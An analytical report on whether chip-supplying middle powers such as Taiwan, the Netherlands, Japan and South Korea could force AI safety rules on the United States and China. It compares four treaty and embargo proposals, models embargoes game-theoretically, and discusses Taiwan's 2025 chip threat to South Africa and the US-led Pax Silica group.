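A safety rule for every leading AI developer would have to bind companies in both the United States and China. No other government could impose such a rule alone, but several control parts of the chip supply chain that both countries rely on. Four proposals would use that control. Under two of them, middle powers (states other than the United States and China with enough economic or technical weight to matter in AI) would act together without waiting for either country. The other two would require the United States to take part.

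### Plans for middle powers to act without the United States

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a treaty among middle powers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at every intellectual task. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country continued dangerous research, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

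The treaty would specify in advance which research triggers which penalty. All members would impose each penalty together, so the target would have to retaliate against all of them rather than only the first to act. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, rejects the plan but calls it honest about what it would take to change AI development from outside.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. The threshold would let countries sign early without provoking the superpowers before the coalition was strong enough to matter. But chip producers would find the population condition hard to meet. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have just over a quarter of world GDP but less than a tenth of the world's people, so they would need India, or several countries as large as Brazil and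 Indonesia. A coalition could also meet both conditions without Taiwan or the Netherlands, in which case it would have many consumers but control few of the chokepoints in chip production.

Forethought wants middle powers to keep supplying the United States with chips and chipmaking equipment in return for access to the best American models. Their companies could buy the models on the same terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to that of the American military. If the United States refused, the middle powers would sell the chips and equipment to China. Forethought admits that this threat is far outside what politicians would consider today.

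The fear of losing access has some basis. Brookings reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

Forethought also worries that the United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence and no longer needed allies. It suggests "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. It also suggests that developers design superintelligence to refuse any order to attack or dominate the middle powers. Forethought concedes that this second safeguard would bind the United States only if Americans permanently handed military and political power to AI, and that it would be very hard to verify.

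The two most important suppliers, ASML and Taiwan, can make only a weak threat to switch to China. ASML needs American light sources for its EUV machines, and the foreign direct product rule gives the United States a legal claim over where the machines go. If Taiwan switched, it would strengthen a government that claims the island as its territory. South Korea's memory makers already have factories in China and could switch more easily, but the United States has its own memory supplier, Micron.

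Access to models is also not a safety requirement. Forethought says stronger middle powers might press the superpowers to slow down reckless development, but a government that has used its leverage to get access will have less left to press them with. Forethought also acknowledges that a larger number of powerful states could lead to more racing and more wars.

### Agreements that need the United States

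In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also ban some research and require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to keep them in a monitored facility.

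These limits are very strict. The ban would start at a tenth of the computing power at which the EU presumes a model needs special safety measures, and DeepSeek used about four times the permitted amount to train its R1 model. Scher and colleagues choose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and better algorithms keep letting developers achieve more with the same amount of computation.

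Under the proposal, the two leading countries would use their influence to bring in most others, offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as rewards. Countries that refused could face sanctions, visa bans, and export controls on chips and the inputs needed to make them. If all else failed, members could disrupt the forbidden work directly. Article XII of an earlier version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows such action only as a last resort and, outside emergencies, only after steps such as trade restrictions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

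Chip producers would mostly help enforce this treaty rather than force the superpowers to sign it. But the United States and China could add countries with "specific leverage over AI development" to its governing council, and the Netherlands and Taiwan would have a good claim to seats.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. An international AI agency would set standards for regulating frontier models and check whether countries met them. Members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the standards.

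Belfield thinks an agreement on AI chips would need the active participation of only five states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies worldwide, while the goods that nuclear suppliers control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The agreement would cover only the newest AI chips, which Belfield estimates make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips.

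Of the four proposals, this one comes closest to using chips to enforce a safety requirement. But the United States has no general federal law on frontier models, so it might not meet the standard itself. Taiwan makes most of the chips that American companies design, and a strict reading of the agreement would require Taiwan to stop sending them to American data centres. The United States would be unlikely to sign on those terms.

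| Proposal | Demand | Target | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture and ControlAI | Stop work towards superintelligence | Every country, including the United States and China | Export bans, rising to economic isolation |
| Forethought | Let middle powers use the best models | United States | Chips and equipment go to China instead |
| MIRI | Accept limits on training, research and chip use | Every country, beginning with the United States and China | Export controls, sanctions, disruption |
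| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulate frontier AI to an international standard | Countries that import AI chips | No more advanced chips |

### When one supplier is enough

Whether a joint threat would hold depends partly on which of the members' products are complements and which are substitutes. Lithography machines, fabrication and memory are complements because a chipmaker needs all three, while one company's memory is a substitute for another's because a chipmaker can use either.

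In the first example, three countries supply complementary inputs for AI chips. One provides the machines, another the fabrication and the third the memory. The target country has no other source for any of these, so each supplier can stop the supply by itself. The target would lose 90 a year without new AI chips, and a safety rule would cost it 60. Each supplier wants the rule, but would drop the embargo in return for a payment of 25 or to avoid a threatened loss of 25.

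If only one country withholds chips, the target pays it 25, gets its chips and avoids the rule. If two withhold, the target pays 50, which is still less than the 60 that accepting the rule would cost. If all three withhold, it would have to pay 75, so it accepts the rule. The extra members do no additional harm to the target, but they raise the price of ending the embargo above the cost of the rule.

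Paying the three countries one at a time would cost the target even more. Once it had paid two of them 25 each, the third could ask for almost 60, since the target's only alternative would be to accept the rule. The target can avoid this by promising payments that are due only if all three resume supply, but it still has to pay 75 in total.

Substitutes have the opposite effect. Suppose three countries each have a memory maker that could supply everything the target needs. An embargo works only if all three join, and the target can end it by paying one of them 25. It might pay even less, because the country that breaks the embargo also wins the other two countries' customers. Each member knows this, so each has a reason to defect first.

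An embargo by memory makers would be much stronger when their factories were full than during a slump, when each would have spare capacity to replace the others' supply. If each maker can supply only a third of what the target needs, winning one back restores 30 of the lost 90 at a cost of 25, a net gain of 5. Winning back all three gains 15. Accepting the rule gains 30, so the embargo holds.

Chip suppliers differ in how easily they can be replaced. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines. TSMC makes some advanced chips in Arizona, where American law applies, and Intel and Samsung could take over a little of its other work. Micron would keep supplying memory to American companies whatever South Korea did. An embargo of the United States would therefore have to depend mainly on Taiwan and the Netherlands. An embargo of China that the United States joined would have fewer gaps.

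A country that stops one stage of chip production also hurts the suppliers of the other stages. If Taiwan stopped making accelerators, South Korea would lose most of its sales of high-bandwidth memory, because there would be no processors to use it with. South Korea could join the embargo and lose little more, or side with the target and press Taiwan to resume. A coalition would need to settle beforehand how its members would respond, perhaps by agreeing to share the losses.

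### Fast and slow embargoes

Stopping shipments of finished chips would affect data centres within weeks. If chip factories started no new wafers, the effect would take several months, because advanced chips spend months in production. A ban on new lithography machines would take much longer to have an effect, since factories would keep using the machines they had.

If Epoch AI's growth trend continues and all chip shipments stop in January 2027, the world's stock of AI chips that December would be 30 percent of what it would otherwise have been. If ASML stopped delivering machines instead, and a new machine needs 18 months before its output reaches data centres, the stock would not be affected until the middle of 2028. Even then, new chips would keep arriving at the existing rate.

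Slow embargoes are easier for the members to bear. ASML would lose sales but could make them up later, while Taiwan would lose a large part of its exports at once. But a slow one gives the target time to approach members separately, develop substitutes or finish the project that the coalition wants to stop. Members could speed it up by refusing to service existing machines, though that would make the conflict much more open.

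Belfield argues that chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. The argument applies well to a country that wants to keep competing for years, but less well to a developer that already has enough chips for the model it wants to build.

### Keeping the coalition together

Leicht sees "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection" in the Conjecture and ControlAI plan. The United States could approach members separately, offering one country lower tariffs, threatening another with higher ones and promising a third better access to AI. One of the plan's authors accepts that the first version did not address such pressure, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect.

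Penalties would help most where the members supply complements. In the example with complements, a penalty of 10 would raise the price of winning back each country from 25 to 35. Two countries would then be enough to hold the embargo, because winning back both would cost the target 70. With three memory makers that have plenty of spare capacity, the penalty would have to exceed 35 to stop the target from buying off one of them. The coalition would also have to be willing to impose the penalty. It could refuse to send machines to Taiwan if Taiwan defected, but this would take a year or more to hurt, and a country that expected such treatment might never join.

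According to MIRI's *Summary*, its draft includes a procedure for orderly withdrawal. That makes joining less risky, but it also gives the target a lawful way to break up the group.

Dependence on American defence is a harder problem. South Korea and Japan host American troops, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Taiwan relies on American weapons and hopes for American help. The United States could threaten to withdraw this military support, which is worth far more to these countries than their chip sales. This is why the Netherlands did not meet Dylan's condition that a middle power be able to withstand escalation.

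The threat is not entirely credible, since abandoning Taiwan would endanger the factories the United States was trying to get back. But a government that feared invasion would be reluctant to test it. Forethought advises middle powers to keep their nuclear weapons, which helps Britain and France but none of the main chip producers. Conjecture and ControlAI hope that economic pressure would slow the superpowers long enough for the members to build up their own military deterrence, but the members would not yet have it during the most dangerous part of the dispute.

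Middle powers also disagree about what threatens them. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* points out that they share little beyond a wish to avoid permanent dependence on Washington or Beijing. A government that mainly fears China will hesitate to weaken the United States, and one that expects AI to bring growth will not want to stop it. The defence of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan is that the members' leaders would have to be deeply convinced of the danger, because weaker motives would be easy to undermine. Some might also join out of fear that the winner of the AI race would permanently dominate everyone else.

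Leicht doubts that governments short of money and influence will use their leverage for a global cause. He wants safety advocates to help middle powers protect themselves from the misuse of AI and from economic decline. Bargaining theory gives him some support, since a government counts only its own benefit from a rule that protects everyone. But if leaders came to believe that superintelligence would probably destroy their own countries, serving the national interest would also serve the global cause. Leicht thinks that chip-producing countries have "real leverage". He calls using it "economically suicidal" but allows that they might use it if the next few years go badly enough.

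An embargo would also encourage the target to build its own supply. Belfield replies that the existing supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and that its near-monopolies have survived even though their high profits ought to attract competitors. This is convincing for China. But the United States already has Intel, Micron, TSMC's American factories and ASML's light-source business in California, so its dependence on the coalition might shrink sooner, though still not within a year or two.

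The threat of losing chips may not sway a leader who expects to win a decisive military advantage soon. In the examples above, the target accepted a loss of 60 from obeying the rule to avoid losing 90. Suppose its president also believes that obeying means giving up a one-in-five chance of an advantage worth 1,000. That adds 200 to the loss from obeying, for a total of 260, so the president would rather lose the chips. Conjecture and ControlAI concede that even complete economic isolation might fail at that stage, so they want countries to sign early and they include a right of self-defence.

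An embargo could still slow such a leader without persuading them, by leaving developers with fewer chips. To do that, the coalition would need to stop shipments of finished chips, because a ban on new chipmaking machines would take effect too late. Forethought's demand is easier to meet because American developers already want foreign customers, so a president could grant access without giving up the race.

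### Taiwan's threat to South Africa

Taiwan has already tried a small version of such a threat alone. In July 2025 South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative offices, renamed them, and repeated its demand that the main one move from Pretoria, the administrative capital, to Johannesburg. Taiwan blamed Chinese pressure. On 23 September it announced that exporters would need approval to send 47 products, including chips and memory, to South Africa. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) calls this the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a close partner of China.

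Two days later Taiwan suspended the plan because South Africa had agreed to talk. The restrictions would have started in late November, after a two-month notice period, but the government never published the formal notice that would have begun that period, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan suspends tech export rules after S. Africa agrees to talk* (2025).

Carrying out the threat would have cost Taiwan almost nothing. Taipei Times (2025) puts Taiwan's exports of the listed goods to South Africa at roughly $4 million in 2024. But South Africa had other suppliers. Daily Maverick's *Unforced error* (2025) reports China's claim that it had sold South Africa three times as many chips as Taiwan had that year and was ready to fill the gap. If China and Taiwan had been the only suppliers, Taiwan's share would have been a quarter. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, the cut-off formula then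 gives a rise of about 15 percent in the cost of imported chips. Any other suppliers would have made the rise smaller.

South Africa's concession was small too. It sent Taiwan a proposal for a new agreement, and Taiwan suggested talks in January 2026, according to UDN's *南非政府要求台駐處遷離 國會議員批決策不透明*. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to protest 'Taiwan, China' name in South Africa's ETA system* (2026) reports that by July the two sides had exchanged written proposals but had held no talks to resolve the dispute. In November South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said the decision to move the office was not open to review (UA.News' *Taiwan ignores South Africa’s Pretoria office relocation demand*).

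The office is still in Pretoria, but probably not because of Taiwan's chips. Taiwan owns the building, and Lamola says South Africa's constitutional protection of property limits the government's power to remove the office.

BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) interprets Taiwan's quick suspension of the restrictions as a sign that it was uncomfortable using chips as leverage. The suspension could also mean that Taiwan took the best offer available before South Africa discovered how little the restrictions would hurt. In November 2025, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said chip controls were still an option, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

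Most of the products were ordinary ones that other sellers also offered, so the episode is poor evidence of what would happen if TSMC stopped making AI accelerators. It is more useful for understanding how a coalition might back down, because Taiwan dropped its pressure in return for a promise to talk, even though the other country could do it far less harm than the United States or China could.

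### Pax Silica

Most of the possible members of a chip coalition have joined Pax Silica, a coalition led by the United States. It began in December 2025 as an agreement to strengthen AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF (2026) counts seven original signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands and the EU had joined by June, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Taiwan was only a guest when the group began (Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*), and The National does not list it as a member.

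The group aims mainly to reduce its members' reliance on China. Its American organiser, Jacob Helberg, said that by signing "we say no to weaponised dependency" (Central Chronicle's *US says 'Pax Silica' declaration rejects weaponised dependency*). But members often reduce this reliance by depending more on the United States and their other partners. This helps them resist Chinese pressure, though it can make American pressure harder to resist.

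Pax Silica's position on regulation also conflicts with most of the proposals for a chip coalition. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Helberg said that governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". Such statements would not legally stop a signatory from backing a safety requirement, and the EU signed while keeping its AI Act. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) noted at the time that the group was still based on declarations of principle.

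On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, signed a further declaration in San Francisco. According to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they called protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour and resolved to set up working groups. The proposed subjects include supply-chain cooperation and the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the American government's current term, which some signatories take to mean AI in general. The Netherlands, the EU and Taiwan did not sign.

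The working groups could help the Secure Chips Agreement, since they bring together three of Belfield's five supplier states and already deal with protecting technology. Members could use them to agree to track chips, and later to sell chips only to countries that regulate frontier AI. Both steps would need support from the American government, which convenes the group but opposes strict rules.

Pax Silica makes a coalition against the United States less likely. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, in *Pax Silica*, describe the members as complementary, with at least one able to contribute at every stage of the supply chain. A joint embargo holds best when members complement each other in this way. But the San Francisco signatories also want to diversify supply and build capacity across the group. If they succeed, several members will be able to do work that only one can do now, and the United States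 will need to keep only one of them on its side at each stage.
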